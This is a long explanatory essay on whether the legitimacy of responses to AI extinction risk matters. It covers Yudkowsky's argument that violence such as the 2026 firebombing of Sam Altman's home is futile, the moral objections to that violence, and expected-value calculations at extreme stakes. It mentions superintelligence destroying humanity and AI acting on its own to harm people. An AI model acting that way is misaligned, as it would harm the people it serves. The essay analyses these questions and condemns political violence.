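# Does the legitimacy of responses to AI risk matter when catastrophic risk is assumed?

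## What does it mean to call a response to AI risk legitimate?

Some researchers, officials and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence may kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Most of them worry that companies will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They have proposed many responses, including public argument, new laws, treaties that states would enforce by military force, and building the technology first to make sure it is built safely. An attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the ethics of unlawful responses a practical matter.

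People often confuse two disputes about AI risk. One is about how large the risk is. The other is about whether, if the risk is large, we should discuss only what would work, or whether it still matters who acts, what right they have to act, and what they do to other people in the process. These additional concerns are usually called legitimacy.

### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy is the moral standing of an act or a use of power. It depends on who acts, by what procedure and within what limits, as well as on the result. Philosophers developed the idea for governments. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* describes it as the standing of a ruling organisation, such as a state, an international agency or a municipality, to exercise authority and power. One can also ask about the standing of those who don't govern, such as a protester who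 blocks a road or a software company that releases a dangerous product, because their actions also affect people who never agreed to them.

The most usable set of questions for doing so comes from Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a philosopher's lecture on the power that online platforms and AI systems hold over their users. Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. To argue that all three matter, he imagines a person A who has governing power over B, C and D and uses it for good ends. If no rules bind A, the others are safe only as long as A continues to behave well, so they are not free. If A alone decides which ends are good and the others cannot hold A to account, they are not A's equals, and the four are not governing themselves collectively. A cost-benefit analysis would miss these problems, because A's power might still deliver all the promised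 benefits.

Binding procedures answer the "how" question because they limit A and give B, C and D some power over A in return. They are not enough to answer the "who" question. Lazar thinks the right to govern has to come from the community that lives under the power, through democratic procedures. He finds the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but he denies that it has authority to govern because the company set it up unilaterally. He similarly objects that firms advertising how well they have aligned their AI models with human values have at best answered the "what" question.

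Lazar allows an exception for grave and urgent threats, when unaccountable power may be the only means to an end important enough to override these objections. He expects such emergencies to be rare. He also says the exception does not apply if someone could meet the objections without unreasonable sacrifice, even if the end would have outweighed them, because then there was no need to override them.

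He uses "legitimacy" only for the "how" question and "authority" for the answer to the "who" question, though he notes that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right to govern. The broad sense, which covers both questions, is more convenient for a debate that ranges from street protest to treaties.

Some theories of legitimacy rely less on procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Joseph Raz's view that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A competent AI regulator might pass that test without any vote. A single act that happened to turn out well would not, because the test is whether people do well to accept an authority's directives as binding.

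Four other properties are easy to mistake for legitimacy, and each can come apart from it.

- Legality is conformity with the law as it stands. Facebook broke no law by creating its Oversight Board, and on Lazar's account the board lacks authority anyway.
- Moral permissibility is a matter of whether an act is wrong. An elected parliament that passes an unjust tax by a fair vote has the standing to pass it, and does wrong in passing it. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and unjust in this way. Philip Pettit allows the reverse as well, a just social order that a state imposes in an improper way. (Permissibility and legality come apart too: Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of taking food from a supermarket's bin, which is morally fine and against the law.)
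- Perceived legitimacy is the fact that people accept an act or an authority as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense only, and traced the acceptance to tradition, to faith in a leader, or to trust in legal rules. A dictator whose subjects revere him because he controls what they read has a great deal of it. Opinion polls can measure perceived legitimacy, but they cannot show whether people are right to accept what they accept.
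- Effectiveness, for present purposes, is success in lowering the risk from AI. A treaty that every parliament ratifies and no government enforces is legitimate and useless.

### What the catastrophic-risk premise grants

The catastrophic-risk premise is the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that AI poses a substantial risk of human extinction or comparable permanent loss. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used nearly the same wording in a survey of researchers. It asked about advanced AI causing, before 2050, either human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Under the premise, the probability is high enough to worry about, though it need not be near certainty. Nobody recovers from the loss, so people can't try something, fail and do better next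 time, as they usually can.

Some of the best-known pessimists go further than the catastrophic-risk premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argued for a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks their case into three claims: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. A person can accept the catastrophic-risk premise and still think that one of the existing plans has decent odds of working.

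Accepting the premise also doesn't show whether any particular tactic would reduce the risk. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody uses the tactic, and *q* the probability if somebody does. The premise is a claim about *p*, but the case for the tactic depends on the difference, *p* − *q*. Even when *p* is large, that difference can be zero, or negative if the tactic provokes a reaction that makes things worse. Yudkowsky (2026) makes this point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with the example of a child who has cancer. Killing puppies will not cure the child, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

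Even if *p* − *q* is positive, a different tactic might lower the risk by as much or more while imposing less on other people. Someone also has to decide which estimates of *p* and *q* to act on, when the people who will bear the consequences have estimates of their own. Who should make that decision is Lazar's "who" question again, and knowing *p* would not settle it.

As of late 2026, informed people still disagree widely about the premise of catastrophic risk. In Svenska Dagbladet's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some replied that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

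A larger survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, points to widespread concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. "Major risk" is a looser phrase than extinction, so these answers don't quite measure belief in the premise, and the sample is small. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

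Some AI developers reject the premise. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to critics who say that their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world, and they consider the critics' case unfalsifiable. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Others are undecided on principle. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares rests on points that nobody has yet resolved.

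The American public seems more worried than not. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published two days later, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The preference for slowing over stopping matters for anyone who hopes to claim public authorisation, because being worried about AI does not mean consenting to every way of fighting it.

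### The responses in dispute

People who accept the premise have at least six kinds of response to argue about.

- Persuasion, which covers research, journalism, open letters and meetings with officials. The listener stays free to refuse, so questions of standing hardly arise.
- Legislation within one country, for example a ban on new data centres until better regulation exists. Yudkowsky's objection to a ban of that kind was that a superintelligence in another country's data centre could kill people just as easily.
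- Treaties that states enforce by force. Under the proposal that Yudkowsky supports, the specialised chips for training and running large AI systems would sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it with conventional weapons.
- Civil disobedience, which is public, nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change law or policy.
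- Sabotage and violence, whether against property or against people.
- Building the technology in order to make it safer. Yudkowsky cites Elon Musk's stated plan for xAI's Grok models, on which a superintelligence that values truth would keep humans alive because they are a useful source of it.

Company strategy belongs on the list alongside sabotage because a firm that builds a possibly lethal system, reasoning that a rival would build a worse one, exposes everyone to a risk that hardly anyone agreed to take.

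The amount of force in a response is a poor guide to its legitimacy. An airstrike under a treaty would do far more damage than a smashed window, but defenders of the treaty would still call the airstrike lawful force, meaning coercion by a state, or by states under a treaty, according to public rules that people can know and comply with. Yudkowsky uses this feature to distinguish lawful from unlawful violence, because people can predict lawful force and so avoid it. He concedes that predictable force can still be terribly unjust. In Lazar's terms, he has said much about "how" and less about "who", and he leaves open whether a few great powers may impose such a treaty on countries that never signed it.

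### Two moral theories and three positions

Much of the disagreement over these responses goes back to an older one in moral philosophy, between consequentialists and deontologists.

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of acts or rules depends on their outcomes. In its simplest form, act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a classic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain and so thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, giving the past promise no weight of its own. Rule consequentialists apply the test to general rules and judge acts by those rules. Consequentialists also differ over what counts as good. Some include respect for rights,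 but this does not make rights fixed limits, because a person who wants as few rights violations as possible has reason to commit one to prevent two.

Deontology is a family of moral theories that hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the standard example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. An act consequentialist has to approve if nothing else is at stake. A deontologist says the surgeon may not do it, because the patient's right not to be killed is a side constraint, a moral limit on what one may do to others in pursuit of any goal. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes the case that divides the theories most clearly, in which killing one innocent person is the only way to stop other people from killing many more. Consequentialism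 may require the killing, while strict deontology still forbids it. Threshold deontology allows a constraint to be broken when the harm to be averted is large enough.

Three positions on legitimacy and AI risk draw on these theories, though none of them is simply one theory under another name.

The effectiveness-only view is that people debating strategy should consider only whether a tactic would reduce the risk, which makes legitimacy irrelevant. Cummiskey (2020), in *Consequentialism*, describes the thought behind it as a standard charge against consequentialists, that if an action is right because it promotes the good, no action is ruled out on principle alone. But the effectiveness-only view is narrower than consequentialism, because a consequentialist has to count every effect of a tactic, including deaths and damaged institutions, and not only its effect on the risk from AI. To accept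 the effectiveness-only view, a consequentialist would also have to claim that the risk outweighs all the other effects combined.

On the instrumental view, legitimacy matters only because it affects whether a response succeeds. A government whose citizens think it rightful needs less force to get its way, and a movement that disgusts the public may lose the politicians it needs. This view suits a careful consequentialist. One problem is that success in these examples depends mostly on perceived legitimacy, so the view gives much less reason to object to an illegitimate act if it stays secret or if good publicists make it look legitimate.

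The constraint view is that legitimacy limits what people may do even when breaking the limit would succeed. Steingrüber and Baum make the relevant distinction in a related debate about who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They separate the instrumental objection that leaving the choice to experts might produce worse results from the objection that it would impose values on everyone else, which would apply whatever the results. Lazar accepts both kinds of reason, but his constraints are not absolute because he allows exceptions in emergencies.

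In most real cases the three positions lead to the same advice. For example, the main argument against unlawful violence in Yudkowsky's essay is that it would not prevent the catastrophe, and a person who holds any of the three positions can accept that. He adds that this spares everyone an upsetting conversation about terrible acts that would supposedly save the world. People who hold different positions would disagree in that conversation if an unlawful act really would prevent the catastrophe.

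## Is the only question whether a tactic would work?

Nearly every prominent person who warns about AI risk condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. A debate followed over their reasons, and over whether someone who expects AI to kill everyone can sincerely condemn the attack.

### The attack and the criminal case

Early on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail hit a security gate at Altman's house in San Francisco and briefly set it alight. The fire injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he came to the city to kill Altman, threw the device, and threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill the people inside. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's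 home* reports that police found a document on him which, prosecutors say, set out his views on the danger of AI to humanity and listed the names and addresses of people who run or fund AI companies.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to state charges that include attempted murder. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and of possessing an unregistered firearm. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and attributed his actions to an acute mental health crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of one. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard on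 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing that for now, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so as of July no court had tested the prosecutors' account of what he did or why.

### Yudkowsky's argument from futility

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. His central claim is that unlawful violence can't prevent the destruction of the world, and he supports it with four premises.

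Yudkowsky argues that a halt to AI development has to hold everywhere. He sorts dangerous products by how far the danger spreads. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would mostly leave the decision to them and the company. Cigarette smoke also harms people nearby, so cities and countries can try different rules, and people can choose where to live. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet. If Iceland were the only country that still allowed large data centres, a superintelligence built there would kill everyone else too, so driving an AI company out of one city does not protect that city's residents.

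The replaceability premise is that no person or company is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, that would free up chips for its competitors, because Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, already has more buyers than it can supply. Yudkowsky also says that if the person about to make the next discovery died, another researcher would make a similar one a few months later.

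Yudkowsky's premise is that partial success doesn't save a proportional share of lives. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power station reduces warming slightly, whatever happens to the other stations. But shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. The delay would not even be 5 percent, because the pace of research isn't proportional to the number of people doing it.

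The last premise is that violence causes a backlash. Yudkowsky says that movements that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians, and then fail. He appeals to statistics on nonviolent movements without naming a study, and he limits the claim mainly to countries with functioning police.

An attack would lower the probability of catastrophe by *p* − *q*. Reach, replaceability and proportion are reasons to think this difference is about zero. Backlash is a reason to think it is negative, in which case the attack would make extinction more likely.

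Yudkowsky writes that he could have made a moral argument instead, answering the people who taunt his side by saying that those who fear extinction may also have morals. He thinks only some readers would accept that, whereas "It would not work" is an answer for all of them. He is writing partly for impressionable young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. Someone who has already decided that ordinary morality lapses in an emergency won't respond to an appeal to it, but may still care that the attack would achieve nothing.

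A commenter on the essay doubted that it would persuade such a person. Yudkowsky had compared an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, but nobody thinks that puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker could reasonably think that Altman is one of the causes of the race to build superintelligence. The commenter suggested a closer comparison, a person on a crusade against cancer who attacks nuclear power plants. This correction is fair. Because Altman does influence the development of AI, Yudkowsky has to show that somebody else would soon have much the same influence if Altman were gone.

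### The value of delay

Yudkowsky accepts that a partial shutdown gains a little time, but he gives that time almost no weight because he thinks everybody still dies at the end of it. Yet whether everybody dies depends partly on what people do in the meantime. Another commenter objected that if Google's AI lab closed, the world might gain some months to pass global legislation or make a breakthrough in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The commenter added that local efforts can accumulate, and that one state's decision makes it easier for others to follow. The commenter was defending local campaigning, not violence, but the objection also affects the argument against violence.

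Suppose that each extra year brings a probability *r* of a treaty or technical solution that would otherwise come too late. An action that delays superintelligence by *d* years then lowers the risk by roughly *r* × *d*. If the action also angers people and so lowers the chance of a treaty by *c*, it reduces the overall risk only when *r* × *d* is greater than *c*. For example, if *r* were 4 percent a year and the delay three months, the gain would be one percentage point, and a backlash that made a treaty more than one point less likely would outweigh it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if *r* is above zero, it isn't enough for Yudkowsky to say that a halt must be global or that a partial slowdown saves no one. He would have to show that *d* is tiny because others would replace whatever was stopped, or that *c* is large because of backlash.

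Yudkowsky also needs the point about backlash to explain why he objects to violence more than to lawful local action. A national ban on data centres does not apply in other countries, and a company that closes voluntarily can lose its staff to a rival. If these facts alone made an action worthless, lawful efforts would be as worthless as firebombs. He tells campaigners that a national ban is not enough, but he was pleased when the people behind one such proposal added a limit on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, presumably because it brought the proposal closer to a global one. A reply in the comments makes the distinction he needs between local efforts that help to build a coalition for global rules and those, like political violence, that make it harder to build one.

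Several commenters asked for statistics to support the premise that violence causes a backlash. One who had reviewed studies of protest was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Public attitudes can also change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, reports in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that people in an Instagram comment section cheered the attack on Altman, and that polls show large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence. If an attack made its cause more popular, the backlash that Yudkowsky's argument relies on would shrink or disappear.

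The replaceability argument also has a gap. Removing one person changes little, but fear could affect the replacement as well. A commenter made roughly this point, saying that terrorism can change behaviour and draw attention to a cause without stopping AI directly. The best reply in the discussion is that governments treat AI as a core military priority and would protect it. A violent campaign would eventually have to defeat the armed forces of the United States and China, which is much harder than passing a law.

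The treaty Yudkowsky supports would change the facts further. He contrasts an airstrike on a rogue data centre under the treaty with a lone attacker who hits one data centre while all the others keep running. The airstrike would be worth making because its target would be the only unsupervised data centre left. Destroying that one building could then prevent a catastrophe, whoever did it, so any objection to a private attack would have to rest on its side effects, the availability of lawful force, or morality.

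The futility argument is strong in 2026, with several rival companies, a worldwide market for chips and a public that mostly dislikes violence, but it depends on those conditions. One commenter asked Yudkowsky what happens if the law refuses to act, and whether any fundamental moral principle makes violence by private individuals always wrong. Showing that violence is useless doesn't answer either question.

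### Is the restraint strategic or moral?

Alex Campbell has objected that this kind of restraint is strategic, not moral. An X user called phrygian made a similar charge against Yudkowsky in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Phrygian argues that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for rejecting smaller forms of violence is that they are less effective than the state force he supports, so his views would justify violence of any kind.

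The objection to saying only that violence would fail mixes two complaints. One is about character, that a person who says this must be willing to use violence if it would succeed. The other is about the argument, that its reason against violence no longer holds if the facts change.

Mowshowitz has a good reply to the complaint about character. He says people dwell on ineffectiveness because it is less obvious than the immorality of such violence, which nearly everyone already accepts. He compares the critics to someone who asks a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and then gets angry at having had to ask. Leaving a moral reason unsaid is weak evidence that a person doesn't hold it. If a doctor tells a patient that a stolen drug won't help, nobody concludes that the doctor approves of theft. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says someone did ask him whether terrorism would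 be worth it if it worked. Yudkowsky replied that he had not said so, and pointed to an older essay of his against letting ends justify means.

The complaint about the argument is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz answers it by adding the missing moral reason, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective." At the end of his post, he condemns the attacks because they are immoral, they are illegal, and they wouldn't work. His position is therefore a version of the constraint view. Yudkowsky's argument that violence is futile doesn't commit him to that constraint, though the essay also plainly expresses a wish for Altman to live without fear of attack.

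But Mowshowitz asserts the constraint without arguing for it, and he states it in absolute terms. Elsewhere in the post he exempts the force a state needs to enforce its laws, so he doesn't mean that all force is wrong. Readers objected that states began in violence and that overthrowing a corrupt one may require more of it. An opponent of the attack doesn't have to settle the ethics of revolution, but anyone who says "never" needs to explain why the limit holds when everyone's life is at stake, and why it is stricter for private individuals than for governments.

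Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is closer to the argument from futility. Mowshowitz quotes his reply to the idea that even talking about extinction is incitement: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." This is correct if a strategy is bad because it does nothing or does harm. If *p* − *q* is zero or negative, multiplying it by the value of everyone's life does not make it positive. But if *p* − *q* is slightly positive, higher stakes do make the strategy look better to anyone who counts only its effects on the risk. Soares's remark therefore doesn't cover an attack that has a small but real chance of helping.

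Another of Yudkowsky's commenters, who was unsure what to think, explained why the missing moral statement bothers people. When they expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong and instead get a long analysis of whether it would work, they notice that the speaker is no longer following the moral rules they know, and they can't predict what the speaker might do next. The commenter tentatively suggested that ordinary morality may hold in extreme situations because people need to be able to trust each other at the end of the world more than at almost any other time. If so, saying that violence is wrong has a practical value that an argument about tactics lacks, because it lets other people know they will be safe from the speaker even if the tactical facts change.

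### Would a sincere believer turn violent?

The attack revived a taunt that people who warn about extinction had heard for years. Mowshowitz collects many examples. One X user called these people cowards and said "they believe in nothing". Another asked the campaigner Holly Elmore why she didn't attack a data centre if stopping AI was so important. João Camargo called it incoherent to expect AI leaders to cause human extinction but oppose stopping them by force.

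All of these posts assume that a person who believed AI poses a catastrophic risk would turn to violence, or at least have good reason to. People use this assumption in two ways.

The first argument is that people who say they believe in catastrophic AI risk are insincere, because they would be violent if they believed in it and they aren't.

The other use is to attack the belief itself. The reasoning is that if the belief were true, violence would be justified, and since violence is not justified, the belief must be false. Yudkowsky calls this an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of what would follow if people accepted it. He parodies it by imagining laws of physics that prevent a fact from being true if anybody could use it to argue for violence. How dangerous a superintelligence would be depends on how it works and whether people can control it, not on the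 political uses of the answer. Some people draw the weaker conclusion that nobody should voice the belief, whether or not it is true. Shoshana Weissmann, for example, wrote after the attack that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such behaviour and had to stop.

Together, the two uses leave someone who believes in catastrophic AI risk with no acceptable answer. In Mowshowitz's description, believers who support violence are treated as horrible people whom someone must stop, while those who reject it are dismissed. Because either answer is held against the believer, neither is evidence about AI.

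The underlying assumption is doubtful in any case, because it fits badly with how people responded to nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1945 thought that if every country acquired the bomb, somebody would eventually use it and their families would burn. They built a coalition, and eventually an international system to slow the spread of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to show that they meant it.

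If the assumption is about what a believer has reason to do, it leaves out several steps. A believer has reason to attack only if the attack would lower the risk, no less harmful action would lower it as much, and no moral limit rules the attack out. Yudkowsky says an attack would not lower the risk, and Mowshowitz also says that a moral limit forbids it. A believer can consistently reject the attack for either reason alone.

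The same reasoning would apply to people on the other side. Mowshowitz reports that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its critics, arguing that AI will cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. Most people who expect AI to cure diseases have attacked nobody, but it would be silly to infer that they don't really expect the cures.

A more reasonable question behind the taunt is whether people act as if they believe what they say. An X user called Zy joked about "doomers" who reject attacks on researchers as ineffective and then pay an AI company $200 a month, which helps to fund its research. Such choices are a fairer test of belief than violence. Someone who thinks a company may kill everyone might be expected to make sacrifices that harm nobody, such as turning down its job offers, giving up some money or time, or putting up with ridicule.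 But a person can fail this test through weakness or habit and still be sincere, just as many people keep smoking though they believe it is dangerous.

Yudkowsky also argues that the people who use this taunt must expect to benefit from violence, because they provoke it cheerfully. If they thought it would hurt AI development more than it helped them politically, he says, they would be afraid of provoking it. This is weak evidence that violence backfires, though it may persuade an angry young reader. People who post insults online often haven't worked out the consequences, or are sure that nobody will act on what they say. Some may be joking, and a commenter told Yudkowsky that one of the posts he quoted was a joke meant to make the same point he was making. Even opponents who have calculated the effects can be wrong about what would help them.

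### Are people who give warnings partly responsible?

Altman himself raised the question of responsibility in a statement written the night after the attack. He mentioned a recent "incendiary" article about him and said he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He later said he regretted his choice of words. The article was apparently a long profile in *The New Yorker*. Mowshowitz considered the profile fair and accurate, and thought its timing probably had nothing to do with the attack. Altman also wrote in the statement that fear and anxiety about AI are justified.

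Critics of the warnings sometimes call them "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown listener more likely without ordering it. An X user called Tenobrus, whom both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz quote with approval, replied that the term is unfalsifiable and that people of every party use it to blame opponents for acts those opponents had nothing to do with. When somebody brought up the line attributed to King Henry II of England, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", Tenobrus answered that it was different because it was plain incitement. The distinction is useful because Henry's knights could reasonably take him to want a particular man dead, whereas a person who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone hasn't asked for anybody's death.

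Yudkowsky thinks that leaders of a movement have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, but little duty beyond that. Any large population includes some people with severe mental illness, and no leader can guarantee that none of them will act violently. If the chance of a violent listener were reason enough not to give a warning, one disturbed person could decide what everyone else was allowed to discuss. He also argues that the more dangerous AI is, the more people lose if nobody dares to criticise it.

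He accepts that society has a reason to punish movements that seem to gain from violence, even when their leaders condemn it. Otherwise a leader could send assassins and then disown them. But he thinks the punishment can go too far. If a movement is always punished for the acts of anyone who claims its cause, its opponents gain by provoking such acts, much as hostile police might let looters join a peaceful march and then stop the marchers from restraining the looters. He would like society to put some of the blame on those who provoke the violence.

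Mowshowitz argues that campaigners on his own side should consider whether a statement is wise to say, even when they believe it is true. He wants them to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves or that violence was the inevitable result of nobody stopping the companies. He would keep "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and honest estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because these describe cause and effect without assigning moral blame.

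One of his readers found it odd to separate the two, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended but could have foreseen. The comparison does support some duty to be careful with language if violence is a foreseeable effect of it. But a warning, unlike drunk driving, leads to violence only if another person chooses it. Drunk driving also has no public benefit to weigh against the deaths, whereas a true warning about extinction might save everyone, and a mistaken one can be answered in open debate. So there is a good case for a duty to choose words carefully and condemn violence, but a much weaker one for a duty to keep quiet.

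The attack on Altman is poor evidence about how much language matters. According to Mowshowitz, the suspect had posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and none of them explicitly called for violence. He held no formal position in the group, which condemned the attack. Mowshowitz says nobody knows whether what he read there influenced him or whether he went there because he was already frightened. If Ward is right that her client was suffering from acute psychosis, the connection between the warnings and the attack is even harder to trace.

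A newspaper's coverage of the case is easier to judge. Two days after the firebombing, The San Francisco Standard reported what appeared to be a second attack on Altman's house. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the incident had no connection to him. Mowshowitz quotes complaints that the article included the address and a photograph of the house, and calls this the most irresponsible reaction of all. The public needs to hear about a danger to decide what to do about it, but readers didn't need to know where Altman lives.

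## What do extreme stakes do to a calculation of costs and benefits?

The argument from futility doesn't cover tactics that have some chance of working. Many people suspect that consequentialists must approve of almost any such tactic when everyone's life is at stake. A short calculation shows that they are partly right.

### The formula

Let *V* be the loss in a catastrophe. Let *s* be the amount by which a tactic is expected to lower the probability of catastrophe through its intended effect, and *b* the amount by which it is expected to raise that probability through backfire, such as public anger or repression. Let *C* be the direct moral cost, meaning the injuries, deaths and other wrongs that the tactic involves whatever it does to the risk. The net expected value of the tactic is

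(*s* − *b*)*V* − *C*

The difference *s* − *b* is the earlier *p* − *q*, split into a helpful part and a harmful part.

Suppose only people now alive count, so *V* is 8 billion lives. A tactic with an *s* of one in a million and no chance of backfiring will almost certainly save nobody, but it saves 8,000 lives in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). If *b* is two in a million, *s* − *b* is minus one in a million, and the tactic loses 8,000 lives in expectation.

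As Soares's remark about bad strategies implies, raising *V* never turns that loss into a gain, because *V* multiplies *b* and *s* equally. With twice as many lives at stake, the expected loss would be 16,000.

High stakes do reduce the relative weight of *C*, because *V* does not multiply it. A tactic that involves a wrong as bad as ten deaths has positive net value if *s* − *b* is greater than *C* divided by *V*, and that threshold falls as the stakes rise.

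| Lives at stake (*V*) | Expected gain if *s* − *b* is one in a million | Smallest *s* − *b* that outweighs ten deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 lives | 1 in 100 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 lives | 1 in 800 million |
| 10^50 | 10^44 lives | 1 in 10^49 |

With 8 billion lives at stake, *C* affects the answer only if *s* and *b* are equal to within about one part in 800 million. Nobody can estimate political effects that precisely, so in practice *C* drops out of the calculation. So if a consequentialist gives the illegitimacy of an act a finite weight, a large enough catastrophe makes that weight negligible.

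But anything that changes *s* or *b* matters more as *V* grows, and perceived legitimacy may change both. If an outrage loses a movement the support of a few legislators and so raises *b* by one in a million, that matters as much as 8,000 deaths. How often this happens is an empirical question. High stakes thus strengthen the instrumental view of legitimacy but leave almost no weight for the moral standing of the act itself.

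An act consequentialist also has to choose the best option available, so a positive result is not enough. Suppose a person has time either to campaign for a treaty, with an *s* − *b* of two in a million, or to commit sabotage, with an *s* − *b* of one in a million. Choosing sabotage would save 8,000 fewer lives in expectation, even before counting *C*. If the two figures were reversed, the calculation would favour sabotage by nearly as much.

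### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, for decisions with stakes like these. In its best-known form, published in 2013, the rule is that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that Bostrom had already argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and are neutral about risk.

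The rule gets its force from including future people in *V*. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) discusses Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation originating on Earth might support 10^52 happy lives. Even a 1 percent chance of such a future is worth 10^50 lives in expectation. Cutting the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth far more than saving a billion people today.

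Maxipok is less permissive than it sounds. To maximise the probability of an OK outcome, a person has to choose the tactic with the largest *s* − *b*, so an attack that backfires breaks the rule. In *Existential risks*, an earlier paper, Bostrom treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, if our actions can make its probability significantly "greater or smaller", and both directions matter here. The rule also applies only to the pursuit of the impartial good. A deontologist could use it to decide which cause to support and still refuse to kill anyone for it.

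Another limitation of the rule is that it treats all futures without a catastrophe alike. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine that the world's governments could merge into one strong government. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but lock in authoritarian control and make future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. Maxipok favours the merger, even though its expected value is 95 percent of what the future could be worth, compared with 99 percent for the status quo. MacAskill and Assadi trace the mistake to an assumption that nearly all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless, so that only the chance of a very good one matters.

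Their example also shows that large stakes do not always make moral costs negligible. A wrong that permanently damages the world's institutions can destroy a fraction of *V*, and that loss grows as fast as the benefit does. This gives a consequentialist a serious reason to worry about lasting illegitimate power, though not about a single crime with no lasting effects.

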